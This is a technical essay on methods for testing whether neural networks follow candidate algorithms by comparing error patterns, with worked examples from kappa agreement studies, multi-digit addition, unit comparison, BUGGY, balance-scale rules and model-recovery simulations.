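The κ values for the 45 pairs of the ten observers range from 0.150 to 0.812 and average 0.489. The models' scores instead use the share of the ten observers who got each image right, so Athreya and Malladi also compared each observer with the average of the other nine. This gave almost the same value, 0.487. The highest value for a single observer was 0.616, so Claude Opus 4.6 is within the human range.

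This close match depends on using the share of people who were right. *HumanVQA* instead compares each person with the majority answer of the others, which removes much of the individual noise. Its κ of 0.63 for people who read the question first is therefore not comparable with 0.489.

A model can exceed the 0.489 that Athreya and Malladi call a ceiling, because a model that makes no random errors can agree with each person better than two people agree with each other. For the 17 image sets from 2021, *Low-Pass Filtering* calculated that a perfect match to people's errors would give a κ of 0.674, compared with 0.43 between people.

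With only 80 images, the 95% intervals are wide. For a single pair of people with a κ of 0.489, the interval runs from about 0.28 to 0.70. Comparing a model with ten people reduces the noise, but the published accuracies and correlations still imply an interval of roughly 0.47 to 0.70 for Claude Opus 4.6, the top model, and 0.25 to 0.55 for a typical model with a κ of 0.40. Both intervals include 0.489, as do those of many other models.

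Another 13 models had κ values between 0.43 and 0.489, so a different set of 80 silhouettes could easily change which models reach the human level, and how many. GPT-5.4 Pro exceeds the human level by only 0.004, and its score excludes six silhouettes for which it gave no usable answer. The human average is also uncertain, since it comes from ten people and the same 80 images.

Unequal accuracy is less of a problem here than in 2020. The most accurate model got 85% of the silhouettes right, which would still allow a κ of up to about 0.62 with an average observer. Across the 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and κ was only 0.38. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, but its κ was only 0.329.

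### Ordering distortions by difficulty

Averaging over many distortions, as the 2021 study did, can hide differences between easy and hard images. The settings of different distortions are also hard to compare, because nobody can say in advance how much blur is as bad as a given loss of contrast. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* uses people's accuracy as a common scale for the 2021 data. It converts each accuracy *p* to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), subtracts the undistorted images' average, and divides by their standard deviation.

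Suppose people recognise 95% of normal photographs and 70% of blurred ones. As log-odds, these accuracies are 2.94 and 0.85. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the blur's score is (0.85 − 2.94) / 0.5, or about −4.2. Any other distortion with the same score is equally hard for people.

The scores divided the images into four groups, from nearly normal images to ones that people could identify only at chance level. People's mistakes depended more on how hard a distortion was than on its type. In the hardest group, people did not agree with each other, so a low κ between a model and people would not distinguish the model from a person.

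The ranking of models changed between the two middle groups. On moderately distorted images, convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, made more human-like errors than vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. On strongly distorted images, vision transformers made the more human-like errors. Models trained on both images and text did well in both groups, but no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other.

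This scale makes conditions equally hard for people, but not for networks. Under strong blur and noise, the κ of convolutional networks was close to zero. If they recognised far fewer of these images than people did, their low accuracy would have kept κ low regardless of which images they got wrong. The study also divides each model's agreement by the agreement between people, which is an average over only six pairs because each condition had four observers.

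### Applying this to a candidate algorithm

Someone testing an algorithm can avoid much of this trouble by using far more than 160 items and making sure the candidate and the network are about equally accurate on them. Saving every answer takes little space and lets others compare candidates item by item later, which was impossible with the Brain-Score data.

The choice of items is harder to fix. Noisy, rotated or faded photographs are difficult, but nobody designed them to separate two explanations of how a network recognises objects. When CLIP has a κ of 0.28 on such images and another model has 0.24, we can't infer from those values what the two models do differently.

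The cue-conflict images are an exception, since a system that relies on shape and one that relies on texture will give different answers to them. Even there, κ does not depend on which wrong answer a system gives. For a cat with the surface of a clock, a candidate that always names the texture would answer "clock", and an investigator could count how often the network gives that answer. Shape bias is close to such a count. It was 96% for people and 60% for the CLIP model in *Low-Pass Filtering*, and blurring the images raised the model's to 96%. But shape bias excludes every answer that names neither the shape nor the texture, so a network could score 96% while giving unrelated answers to most of the images.

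## Designing items on which candidates disagree

Testing on random items is a slow way to choose between two candidate algorithms, because the candidates usually predict the same response to most of them. *Discriminating items*, on which the candidates predict different responses, are more useful. Since every candidate is a program, an investigator can find these items before running the network.

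### What one discriminating item is worth

Suppose a network follows either candidate A or candidate B, except on 30% of items, where it is right if the candidate is wrong and wrong if the candidate is right. On an item that A gets right and B gets wrong, the network will be right with probability 0.7 if it follows A and 0.3 if it follows B. A correct answer therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and a wrong answer divides them by the same factor. If both candidates get the item right, the network will be right with probability 0.7 whichever one it follows, so its answer doesn't change the odds.

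With a departure rate of ε, the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the true candidate grows on average by

(1 − 2ε) ln[(1 − ε)/ε]

per discriminating item. For 30%, this is 0.4 × 0.847 = 0.339. Going from even odds to 100 to 1 means adding ln 100, or 4.605, which takes 4.605 / 0.339 = 13.6 items, or about 14. If the candidates differ on only 2% of random items, the investigator needs about 700 random items to get those 14.

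| Departure rate | Discriminating items for odds of 100 to 1 | Random items, if 2% discriminate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 100 |
| 10% | 3 | 150 |
| 20% | 6 | 300 |
| 30% | 14 | 700 |
| 40% | 57 | 2,850 |

These numbers are averages. With 14 discriminating items and a departure rate of 30%, the odds reach 100 to 1 in only 58% of experiments. Reaching those odds in 95% of experiments takes 36 discriminating items, or about 1,800 random ones.

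The network's answers can distinguish the candidates better than right/wrong marks can. If each candidate predicts one digit and the network's departures from the correct candidate are spread evenly over the other nine, the network writes the wrong candidate's digit only 3.3% of the time. Each match then multiplies the matching candidate's odds by 21, and three items are usually enough. On addition problems, however, a network that departs from a carrying rule will often write the neighbouring digit, which is what the rival predicts, so it is safer to use 14 items.

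Items on which the candidates agree can still show that both are wrong. They also help to estimate the departure rate, which determines how much each discriminating item counts.

### Choosing the items

The investigator starts by generating a large pool of ordinary items and running every candidate on all of them. For example, when adding two four-digit numbers, one candidate for the leading digit might check only the next two columns for a carry, while another checks all the way to the units. If the first assumes no carry when those two columns don't settle the matter, the candidates differ only when the hundreds and the tens each add up to 9 and the units produce a carry, as in 1476 + 2525 = 4001. This happens in 0.45% of random sums, so finding 14 such items would take about 3,000 sums. A pool of 100,000 sums contains about 450 of them and takes little computation, because the network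 doesn't have to run on the pool.

The test set also needs controls, which are items that look just as difficult but on which the candidate predicts success. The best controls differ from the test items in a single digit. In 246 + 155 = 401, the tens digits add up to 9, so the one-column lookahead rule can't determine whether to carry into the hundreds. In 256 + 155 = 411, they add up to 10, so the rule can determine the carry, but both sums have the same two carries and nearly the same digits. If a network often fails the first kind of item and rarely the second, difficulty with carries or large digits doesn't fully explain its errors.

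Finally, the investigator samples so that each candidate fails about half of the items. This code sorts a pool by which of two candidates is right and draws 100 sums from each group:

```
import random
from collections import defaultdict

groups = defaultdict(list)
for a, b in pool:
    key = (cand_a(a, b) == a + b, cand_b(a, b) == a + b)
    groups[key].append((a, b))
items = [x for g in groups.values() for x in random.sample(g, 100)]
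```

Each candidate should fail some items that the other gets right. Otherwise a network that makes many errors for unrelated reasons will seem to follow whichever candidate fails more often. If items exist for all four combinations of the two candidates passing and failing, each candidate fails 200 of the 400 items, and at least 200 items discriminate between them. Some pairs of candidates never fail together, such as two lookahead rules that settle doubtful cases in opposite ways. For these pairs, a reasonable compromise is 200 items from each of the two discriminating groups and 100 controls, so that each candidate fails 40% of the items.

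Balancing also makes the estimates more precise. The network in the earlier example errs on 80% of the sums that a candidate fails and on 5% of the rest. If the candidate fails 4.5% of random sums, 400 random sums include only 18 failures, and the difference between the network's two error rates has a standard error of about 9.5 percentage points. With 200 sums of each kind, the standard error is 3.2 points. Random sampling would need nearly nine times as many sums to match that precision. As before, κ from the balanced set isn't comparable with κ from random sums.

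### Five sets of 100 sums

Baeumel and colleagues built sets of this kind to test the lookahead rule, each containing 100 sums of two three-digit numbers. The last two columns show the share of correct leading digits, as reported in the first version of their paper.

| Set | Example | Lookahead rule | "Carries are hard" | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No carry, tens don't add up to 9 | 231 + 124 = 355 | right | easy | 100% | 100% |
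| 2. Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 = 361 | right | harder | 100% | 99% |
| 3. Carry from the units passes through the tens | 246 + 155 = 401 | right half the time | hardest | 77% | 81% |
| 4. Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 = 415 | right | harder | 100% | 99% |
| 5. No carry, tens add up to 9 | 256 + 142 = 398 | right half the time | easy | 71% | 86% |

Both the lookahead rule and the simpler idea that carries are hard predict errors on the third set, whose sums have more carries than those in the other sets. The fifth set can distinguish them because its sums have no carries. If carries were the problem, the models should do as well on it as on the first set, but Mistral got 29 of the 100 leading digits wrong and Gemma got 14 wrong, while neither made any errors on the first set. If the two sets were equally hard, all 14 of Gemma's errors would fall in the fifth set only about four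 times in 100,000. The second and fourth sets are also evidence against the carry explanation, since their sums have carries and the models made almost no errors on them.

The five sets weren't designed to test the graded rule, which predicts most errors where the lower digits add up to nearly 100, but suitable items are easy to write:

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Lower digits add up to | Lookahead rule | Graded rule |
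|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 + 241 = 393 | 9 | 93 | often wrong | mostly right |
| 149 + 258 = 407 | 9 | 107 | often wrong | mostly right |
| 149 + 249 = 398 | 8 | 98 | right | often wrong |
| 161 + 241 = 402 | 10 | 102 | right | often wrong |

Baeumel and colleagues made three further sets of 100 six-digit sums for Llama-3-8B, which writes three digits at once. One set has no carries, one has a carry directly from the hundreds into the thousands, and one has a carry from the tens that passes through the hundreds into the thousands, as in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016. The model's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply only on the third set.

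This fits the lookahead rule, but the new sets have no counterpart to the fifth set, and Baeumel and colleagues excluded sums with digits adding up to 9 from the set without carries. Llama-3's real difficulty could therefore be long chains of carries. Sums such as 111,342 + 111,634 = 222,976, where the hundreds digits add up to 9 and nothing carries, would test this.

### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

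Even a large set of items can favour the wrong candidate if the candidates disagree on only a few of them. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" One candidate algorithm converts both quantities to the same unit and compares them. Another gives a weight to each of two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger.

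The correct answer depends on what Sasaki and colleagues call the *quantity margin*, which is the base-10 logarithm of the first quantity minus that of the second, with both in the same unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is log 1.10 − log 1.20, or about −0.04, which is negative because the second quantity is larger. When the margin is far from zero, the cues usually favour the correct answer, so both candidates predict the same choice. When it is near zero and the units differ, the larger number almost always comes with the smaller unit, so the cues conflict.

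Sasaki and colleagues tested seven language models on lengths and masses. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy on metric lengths was 100% for margins between 1 and 2 in either direction. It fell to between 75% and 79% for margins within 0.2 of zero, where the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller.

They then tried to predict the model's preference between the two answers. To measure this preference, they averaged the log-probabilities the model gave to the pieces of text in each answer, then took the difference between the two averages. They fitted linear formulas to 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 others. The table gives R², the share of the variation in preference that each formula explains.

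| What the formula uses | All comparisons | Margins within 0.2 of zero |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both quantities, converted to a common unit | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Sizes of the number difference and the unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Signs of these two differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| The two differences in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |

Near the boundary, the true margin explains almost nothing about the model's preference, while the signs of the two differences still explain 76%. Across all comparisons, the margin alone predicts the preference well, so someone who looked only at the full set might conclude that the model converts units.

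The ranking on all comparisons also depends on the kind of formula. When Sasaki and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves instead of straight lines, the true margin had the highest R² on all comparisons. Near the boundary, the number and unit differences still had by far the highest R². Simpler cues, such as the first digit or the number of digits, explained at most 19% of the variance there.

The fall in R² from 0.690 to 0.022 is weaker evidence against the model using the margin than it looks, because choosing only comparisons with small margins removes most of the variation in the margin. If the range shrinks to a tenth of its size and everything else stays the same, an R² of 0.69 drops to about 0.02 even for a model that uses the margin. The evidence for the cues is their R² of 0.763, because their signs would explain little if the model converted units and added random noise.

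A pair of almost identical questions would test the two candidates more directly. If the model converts units, its choice should change between "110 cm or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m". If it uses only the signs of the two differences, it should choose the same side both times, because the first option has the larger number and the second has the larger unit in both questions.

Sasaki and colleagues also intervened on the network. They searched its internal activity for one part that tracks the number difference and another that tracks the unit difference. During one comparison, they replaced the first part with its values from a second comparison and the other part with its values from a third. They then checked whether the model gave the answer that the two transplanted differences imply. Guessing would succeed half the time. In a version of the test that used the same comparisons for every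 hypothesis, the success rates in Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged over three layers, were:

| What the replaced parts represent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Number difference and unit difference | 89.1% |
| The two quantities on a common scale | 80.8% |
| Number difference and each unit separately | 80.5% |
| Both numbers and both units separately | 77.7% |

In further tests of the first row's hypothesis, swapping the sources of the two parts or choosing the parts at random reduced success to roughly chance. The effect was strongest at the last piece of the second unit, when the model has just read everything it needs.

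These results are good evidence that the network handles the number difference and the unit difference separately, but they don't show that it uses only the signs. Sasaki and colleagues computed the implied answer by adding the full sizes of the two differences, which gives the same answer as exact conversion. A model that compared the numbers and the units separately but precisely would therefore pass this test too. The 80.8% for quantities on a common scale is also well above chance, and Sasaki and colleagues accept that exact and heuristic computation may coexist in one model.

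The cue-based candidate is also limited in scope, because the models in these tests answered immediately. A version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning often converted the units, for example turning 4.597 cm into 45.97 mm before comparing it with 46.431 mm.

### Subtraction tests and balance scales

Richard Burton and his colleagues needed problems that could tell bugs apart for their BUGGY program, because many subtraction bugs give the same answers on easy problems. For 15300 − 9522, which requires several borrows and includes zeros, Brown and colleagues list about two dozen answers from different bugs, so a pupil's answer to this one problem can rule out most of the bugs. The correct answer is 5778, but taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column gives 14222, and borrowing without reducing another digit gives 16888.

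BUGGY was also a game in which teachers had to work out a simulated pupil's bug by setting problems. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13 and tried similar sums, such as 18 + 6. They decided that whenever a column's total reached 10 or more, the pupil added the carry to the total's units digit and wrote the result in the same column. The program then tested them on 21 + 39, where their rule gives 51 but the pupil wrote 15, and on 51 + 1707, where the pupil wrote 21. Adding up all the digits gives all the pupil's answers, but on the team's first sums it gives the same results as their own rule.

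Each of BUGGY's tests had five problems. The program generated a varied set and tried to include three for which the bug produces a wrong answer and two for which it produces the right one, which is close to the half-and-half balance described above. Brown and colleagues had also written a routine that worked out which bugs were still possible and chose problems to distinguish between them. They dropped it because it was too slow and the simpler method worked surprisingly well. Speed is less of a problem now, and even in 1977 simulating all the single and multiple bugs in their addition and subtraction networks took only about two seconds of computing time.

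The psychologist Robert Siegler designed another set of discriminating items in the 1970s. A child sees weights on pegs on both sides of a balance scale and says which side will go down, or whether the scale will balance. Siegler proposed four rules for how children answer:

- Rule I compares only the number of weights.
- Rule II also compares the distances, but only if the weights are equal.
- Rule III always considers both, and guesses if they point to different sides.
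- Rule IV multiplies weight by distance on each side, which is correct.

He then divided the possible problems into six types. Schmidt and Ling give the percentage of correct answers that each rule predicts for each type. The table below adds examples and averages to their figures.

| Problem type | Left side and right side | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 3 weights on peg 2; 3 on peg 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
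| Weight | 4 on peg 2; 2 on peg 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Distance | 3 on peg 4; 3 on peg 2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Conflict, heavier side falls | 4 on peg 2; 2 on peg 3 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, more distant side falls | 4 on peg 1; 2 on peg 3 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Conflict, scale balances | 3 on peg 2; 2 on peg 3 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 100 |
| Average | | 50 | 67 | 67 | 100 |

Rules II and III have the same overall accuracy on a test with equal numbers of each problem type, so the total score can't separate them, but the conflict problems can. On conflict problems where the heavier side falls, a child who follows Rule II is always right, while a child who guesses among three answers has only a 1 in 81 chance of getting four in a row right. Rule III also predicts that children get worse at these problems as they begin to pay attention to distance. If older children simply found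 everything easier, they would get better at them.

Even well-chosen items can separate only the candidates on the list. *Learning to Understand the Balance Beam* (Hardiman, Pollatsek and Well, 1986) reports on 22 university students who didn't know the correct rule. All of them soon realised that weight and distance both matter, but they used a variety of heuristics before finding the rule. Under Rule III, many of these heuristics would count as guessing. For example, a student who adds the weight to the peg number will always say that 4 weights on peg 1 balance 2 weights on peg 3. Recording the answers themselves would reveal such a habit. An investigator testing a network should likewise expect some consistent answers that no candidate predicts.

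### Images and sentences that divide models

If a pool contains too few discriminating items, a computer can construct more. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, did this for nine neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks were the candidates, and the aim was to find which best predicts what people see. The networks nearly always agree on ordinary images, so Golan and colleagues started from random noise and changed it step by step until one network classified it as, say, a 7 and another as a 3.

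Each image's score was the smallest of four numbers: the probability network A gives to the image being a 7, one minus the probability A gives to a 3, the probability network B gives to a 3, and one minus the probability B gives to a 7. If A gives 0.90 to a 7 and 0.10 to a 3, and B gives 0.80 to a 3 and 0.15 to a 7, the four numbers are 0.90, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.85, so the score is 0.80. A high score therefore requires both networks to be confident. Only images scoring at least 0.75 were used.

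Thirty people rated 720 images on which two networks disagreed, 20 for each of the 36 pairs of networks, along with 100 ordinary images. A person can't agree with both networks about such an image, so each response is evidence against at least one of them, and sometimes both. Many images that divided two standard classifiers looked meaningless to people. The network that best predicted people's ratings has a separate model of what each digit looks like, and it classifies an image by which model explains it best. Even this network didn't fully account for the ratings.

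Golan and colleagues write that the ideal method would choose the image whose response is expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is right. They found this too difficult for complex vision networks without strong assumptions. Choosing items this way is much easier when the candidate algorithms return a probability for every answer, because the investigator can calculate the expected gain for each item in the pool, as in the formula for two candidates above.

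In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), Golan, Siegelman and colleagues applied the idea to sentences. They asked 100 people which of two sentences they were more likely to encounter, and compared the answers with the choices of nine language models, from simple word-sequence counts to GPT-2. On random pairs of eight-word sentences from Reddit, the models did not differ significantly in how well they matched people's choices. When the researchers selected pairs from the same source on which two models disagreed, many differences became clear, and GPT-2 and RoBERTa matched people best. In one pair, GPT-2 preferred "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him", while another model and all ten people who saw the pair preferred a sentence about the causes of rust.

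### What selected items cost

Unusual items may lead a system to do something it doesn't normally do. Brown and colleagues describe a pupil who lines numbers up on the left and so computes 185 − 13 as 185 − 130 = 55. The same habit turns 185 − 75 into 185 − 750, which looks impossible, and the pupil may start borrowing in the other direction or taking the smaller digit from the larger. According to Brown and VanLehn, having to reduce a zero can cause the same kind of impasse, so a test full of zeros might mostly measure improvised repairs.

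A network may process a sum with long runs of nines, or an image made from noise, differently from its usual inputs. It is therefore better to select discriminating items from a pool of ordinary ones than to construct them, and best to choose the most ordinary-looking. Using both kinds provides a check. In the sentence study, Golan and colleagues also changed words to make new pairs on which models disagreed. GPT-2 and RoBERTa again did well on these, so the earlier result didn't depend on strange sentences.

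The constructed pairs also show how misleading scores on selected items can be. The weakest models agreed with people far less than half the time, although they had done about as well as the others on random pairs. When two models always disagree and there are only two options, their accuracies must add up to 100%. Suppose two models agree on 90% of ordinary pairs and are right on 85% of those, and the better one is right on 70% of the rest. They score 83.5% and 79.5% on all the ordinary pairs, but 70% and 30% on those where they disagree.

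To estimate accuracy on ordinary items, the investigator can weight the accuracy on each type of item by how common that type is. Sums like those in Baeumel and colleagues' third set make up about 4.5% of random three-digit sums, and those like the fifth set about 5.5%. Mistral got the leading digit right on 77% of the third set, 71% of the fifth and all of the other three, so its expected accuracy on random sums is 0.90 + 0.045 × 0.77 + 0.055 × 0.71, or about 97%. Its measured accuracy on 5,000 random sums was 94.6%, so it made about twice as many errors as expected. For Gemma-7B, the same calculation gives about 98%, close to the measured 97.1%.

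Mistral must therefore make errors on random sums of kinds that the five sets mostly leave out. Some of these errors may come from sums like 256 + 155, where the units digits add up to 10 or more and the tens digits do too, even without the carry. Such sums make up about a fifth of random sums, and none of the five descriptions specifically requires them. Including a few hundred random sums alongside the selected ones would help reveal such a gap, and the errors on them would show which type of item to add.

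## Choosing among several candidates and reading a match

An investigator usually has several candidates. A hypothesis about carries, for example, can have several versions, each version can handle doubtful cases in several ways, and a computer can generate thousands more. The best of many candidates will seem to match the network's errors well partly by luck, even if none of them describes how the network works.

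### The cost of searching

With 400 items and equal accuracies, the κ of an unrelated candidate has a mean of zero and a standard error of 0.05. A single such candidate will seldom score above 0.10, but the best of 50 will score about 0.11 on average, which is 2.25 standard errors above zero. There is a 72% chance that at least one of the 50 exceeds the usual limit of 1.96 standard errors. The last row below is for all possible pairs of the 76 subtraction bugs.

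| Unrelated candidates tried | Expected best κ, 100 items | 400 items | 1,600 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 2,850 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

The table assumes that the candidates are also unrelated to each other. Pairs of bugs often share a bug, so their scores rise and fall together, and the best score will be somewhat lower than the table shows.

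A κ of 0.47 is far above all these values, but shared difficulty would raise them. In the example with 200 easy and 200 hard sums, unrelated candidates average a κ of 0.33, and the best of 50 averages 0.44. A single unrelated candidate reaches 0.47 about four times in 1,000, but at least one of 50 does so roughly one time in six.

The shuffling test can account for the search if the investigator repeats the whole search on every shuffle. In this code, `candidates` is a list with each candidate's right/wrong marks, `s` holds the network's marks, and `kappa` and `rng` are as before:

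```
best = []
for _ in range(2000):
    t = rng.permutation(s)
    best.append(max(kappa(r, t) for r in candidates))
limit = np.percentile(best, 95)
```

For 50 unrelated candidates and 400 items, the limit is about 0.15. If the items vary in difficulty, the shuffling must stay within groups of equally difficult items. The list must also include candidates that the investigator tried and dropped, since they had the same chance of being the best match.

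### Likelihoods with a slip rate

The *likelihood* of a candidate is the probability it gives to the network's actual responses. A program that never slips gives zero probability to every response it doesn't predict, so a single departure would rule it out. A slip rate ε prevents this. The simplest version, as *Stochastic heuristics for decisions under risk and uncertainty* explains, is the same for all items and spreads ε equally over the other possible answers. For right/wrong marks that match on *m* of *n* items,

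log-likelihood = *m* ln(1 − ε) + (*n* − *m*) ln ε,

which is highest when ε equals the share of mismatches.

Definitions of ε vary. *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models* (Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers, 2013) defines it as the probability of responding at random. With two possible responses, half of the random ones match the prediction, so this ε is twice the probability of a response that differs from the prediction.

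In the earlier comparison of two candidates on 400 problems, the original candidate's marks matched the network's on 320, and the rival's matched on 296. The table adds a baseline that uses neither candidate and gives every problem a 25% chance of an error. Values closer to zero are better.

| | One slip rate | Separate slip rates for predicted successes and predicted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original candidate | −200.2 | −185.1 |
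| Rival | −229.2 | −207.6 |
| 25% chance of error on every problem | −224.9 | −224.9 |

With a single slip rate, the rival does worse than the baseline, although its κ of 0.31 is clearly above zero. The single rate means the rival predicts network errors on 74% of the problems the rival fails, but the network made errors on only 48% of them. Separate rates fix this, and they also suit slips that mostly turn right answers into wrong ones.

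The baseline also matters. *Most people do not ignore salient invalid cues in memory-based decisions* classifies people by the strategy with the highest likelihood, but counts them as guessing if that strategy's error rate is 0.40 or more. This rule makes sense for choices between two options. But if a network is 75% accurate, a candidate that always gives the correct answer would pass with an error rate of 0.25, even though it predicts none of the network's errors.

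### New items and a charge for flexibility

As with fitted parameters, the simplest protection against luck is to test the winner on new items. If all 50 candidates are unrelated to the network, the winner's κ will fall from about 0.11 to about zero. When the items are sums, the investigator can write a second set instead of splitting the first.

If new items are hard to obtain, a penalty for extra parameters can partly replace them. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* describes the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is −2 times the log-likelihood plus ln *n* for each fitted parameter, where *n* is the number of items. The candidate with the lowest BIC is preferred. With 400 items, an extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by at least 3.0 to lower the BIC. Adding the second slip rate raised the original candidate's log-likelihood by 15.1.

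Scheibehenne and colleagues prefer the *Bayes factor*. It averages a model's likelihood over all its parameter values, weighted by how plausible each value was before seeing the data, and compares this average with another model's. The same averaging can correct for searching through many candidates. If 50 candidates were equally plausible and only one fits, averaging over them divides its likelihood by 50, which lowers the log-likelihood by ln 50, or 3.9. The original candidate beats the baseline by at least 24.8, so it would still be well ahead after this correction.

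Counting parameters can be misleading, however. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure a model's flexibility by fitting it to made-up data. They draw random data sets that meet a few basic conditions, such as people preferring more money to less. For each data set, they divide the model's error by a naive rule's error. The average of these ratios is the model's *restrictiveness*, which is 0 for a model that fits every data set perfectly and 1 for a model that never improves on the naive rule.

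They applied this to cumulative prospect theory, a theory of how people value gambles. A version with only three parameters predicted real choices almost as well as possible, but it also fitted most of the made-up data, so its success on real data is less impressive than it looks. In *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), limiting the theory's parameters in advance to values from earlier research raised its restrictiveness by 0.816, on a scale that ends at 1.

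For error profiles, the investigator can create the made-up data by shuffling the network's own marks. Every parameter is then refitted on each shuffle, as the code above repeats the search. If a candidate family fits the shuffled profiles nearly as well as the real profile, its fit to the real profile is no evidence for that family.

### Tracing simulated errors back to their source

Before running the network, the investigator should check that the method can find the right candidate when it is on the list. In a *recovery test*, each candidate in turn plays the network:

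1. Generate responses from one candidate on the planned items, with realistic slips.
2. Fit all the candidates to these responses and note which one wins.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times for every candidate.
4. Tabulate how often each candidate wins on data from each source.

Take two candidates, A and B, and a mixture that follows A on a random half of the items and B on the rest. If A and B predict different marks on 2% of random items, a test of 400 items contains eight discriminating ones, and only these eight can separate the three. With known slip rates, the chances follow directly from the binomial distribution:

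| Source of the errors | Slip rate | A wins | Mixture wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Mixture | 10% | 14% | 71% | 14% |
| B | 10% | 0% | 4% | 96% |
| A | 30% | 81% | 14% | 6% |
| Mixture | 30% | 36% | 27% | 36% |
| B | 30% | 6% | 14% | 81% |

At a 30% slip rate, the method usually mistakes the mixture for one of the pure candidates. Forty discriminating items would raise recovery at that rate to 88% for A and B and 85% for the mixture.

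The rows give the chance that a candidate wins if it is the source. After the experiment, the investigator needs the reverse, the chance that the winner is the source. If all three candidates were equally likely at the start, dividing each entry by its column total for that slip rate gives this chance. At 10% slips, a win for A means an 87% chance that A is the source. At 30% slips, that chance falls to 66%, and a win for the mixture means only a 50% chance that the mixture is the source.

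The two probabilities can be very different. *Ten simple rules* gives an example with five models of how people learn from rewards. The simplest model won every time on data it had generated, but it also won so often on other models' data that when it won, there was only a 54% chance that it was the source. The most complex model won on only 30% of the data sets it had generated, but when it won, it was the source 97% of the time.

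Large samples and new test items don't guarantee that a comparison will identify the right candidate if the candidates are very flexible. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested 20 vision networks as models of how people pick the odd one out of three photographs. They fitted a large matrix of weights to each network's internal features so that its choices resembled people's. Then they generated artificial choices from one network at a time and refitted all 20 to those choices. The network that had generated the choices matched them best less than half the time with 100,000 trials and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million, although the scoring always used new images.

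One network, a version of CLIP, repeatedly fit data produced by other networks better than those networks did. Using the same number of weights for every network didn't fix this. Allowing fewer weights made it easier to identify which network had produced the data, but the networks then predicted people's real choices less well. A candidate algorithm with only one or two slip rates is far less flexible than these networks, which is a good reason not to add more.

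A recovery test only covers the candidates on the list. If the network's real procedure isn't among them, the winner is only the closest of the wrong candidates. *Ten simple rules* therefore recommends simulating the winner and checking whether it reproduces the main patterns in the data. For a carrying rule, these patterns might be the network's accuracy on each type of sum and the position of its first wrong digit.

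### One algorithm with slips or a mixture of heuristics

A network may have no single procedure for a task. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour certain answers, such as those in a certain range or with a certain digit pattern. Such a mixture is a legitimate candidate, but it is hard to refute because one can always add another rule to capture whatever the existing ones miss. Scheibehenne and colleagues call this problem *strategy sprawl*.

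If an investigator fits a weighted sum of 50 unrelated rules to a network's marks on 400 items, the sum will on average explain 50/399, or 12.5%, of the variation in those marks by chance. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, three times what the best of the 50 rules would reach on its own by chance. With 399 rules, the sum can fit any set of marks perfectly.

Scheibehenne and colleagues write a mixture as a list of strategies with a probability for each. The probability of a response is then

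π₁ × (its probability under strategy 1) + π₂ × (its probability under strategy 2) + …,

where the π values add up to 1. For two strategies, the items on which they agree help to separate a mixture from slips. Suppose the network sides with A on 70% of the discriminating items. If it also departs from both candidates on 30% of the items where they agree, A with a slip rate of 30% explains everything. If it departs on only 10% of those items, slips can't account for the other result. With *h* for the share of discriminating items on which the network sides with A, the weight of A is

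π = (*h* − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

which gives (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 0.75. This works only if slips are equally common on both kinds of items, so the two kinds should look equally difficult.

A weight of 0.75 doesn't specify which items get which strategy. Unless the network selects a strategy at random on every run, a good mixture needs a rule for assigning them, such as "count up for small numbers", which one pupil in the BUGGY research seemed to follow. A mixture with such a rule makes a definite prediction for every item, so an investigator can test it like any other candidate.

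In the quantity study by Sasaki and colleagues, adding more heuristics improved the fit on typical items but worsened it on the most informative ones, where the two quantities were nearly equal. They fitted two formulas to a broad range of comparisons, one using only the signs of the number and unit differences and the other using their largest set of cues. The larger set explained 88.6% of the variation in the model's preferences over all comparisons, more than the two signs did, but only 68.7% on the near-equal ones, where the two signs explained more.

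Sometimes two candidate algorithms compute the same function. Suppose a system chooses between two options by comparing four yes/no features. One strategy, *take the best*, decides by the most important feature on which the options differ. Another picks the option with the larger weighted sum of features. If the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight is larger than the sum of the later ones, so the two strategies always make the same choice and no choice data could distinguish them.

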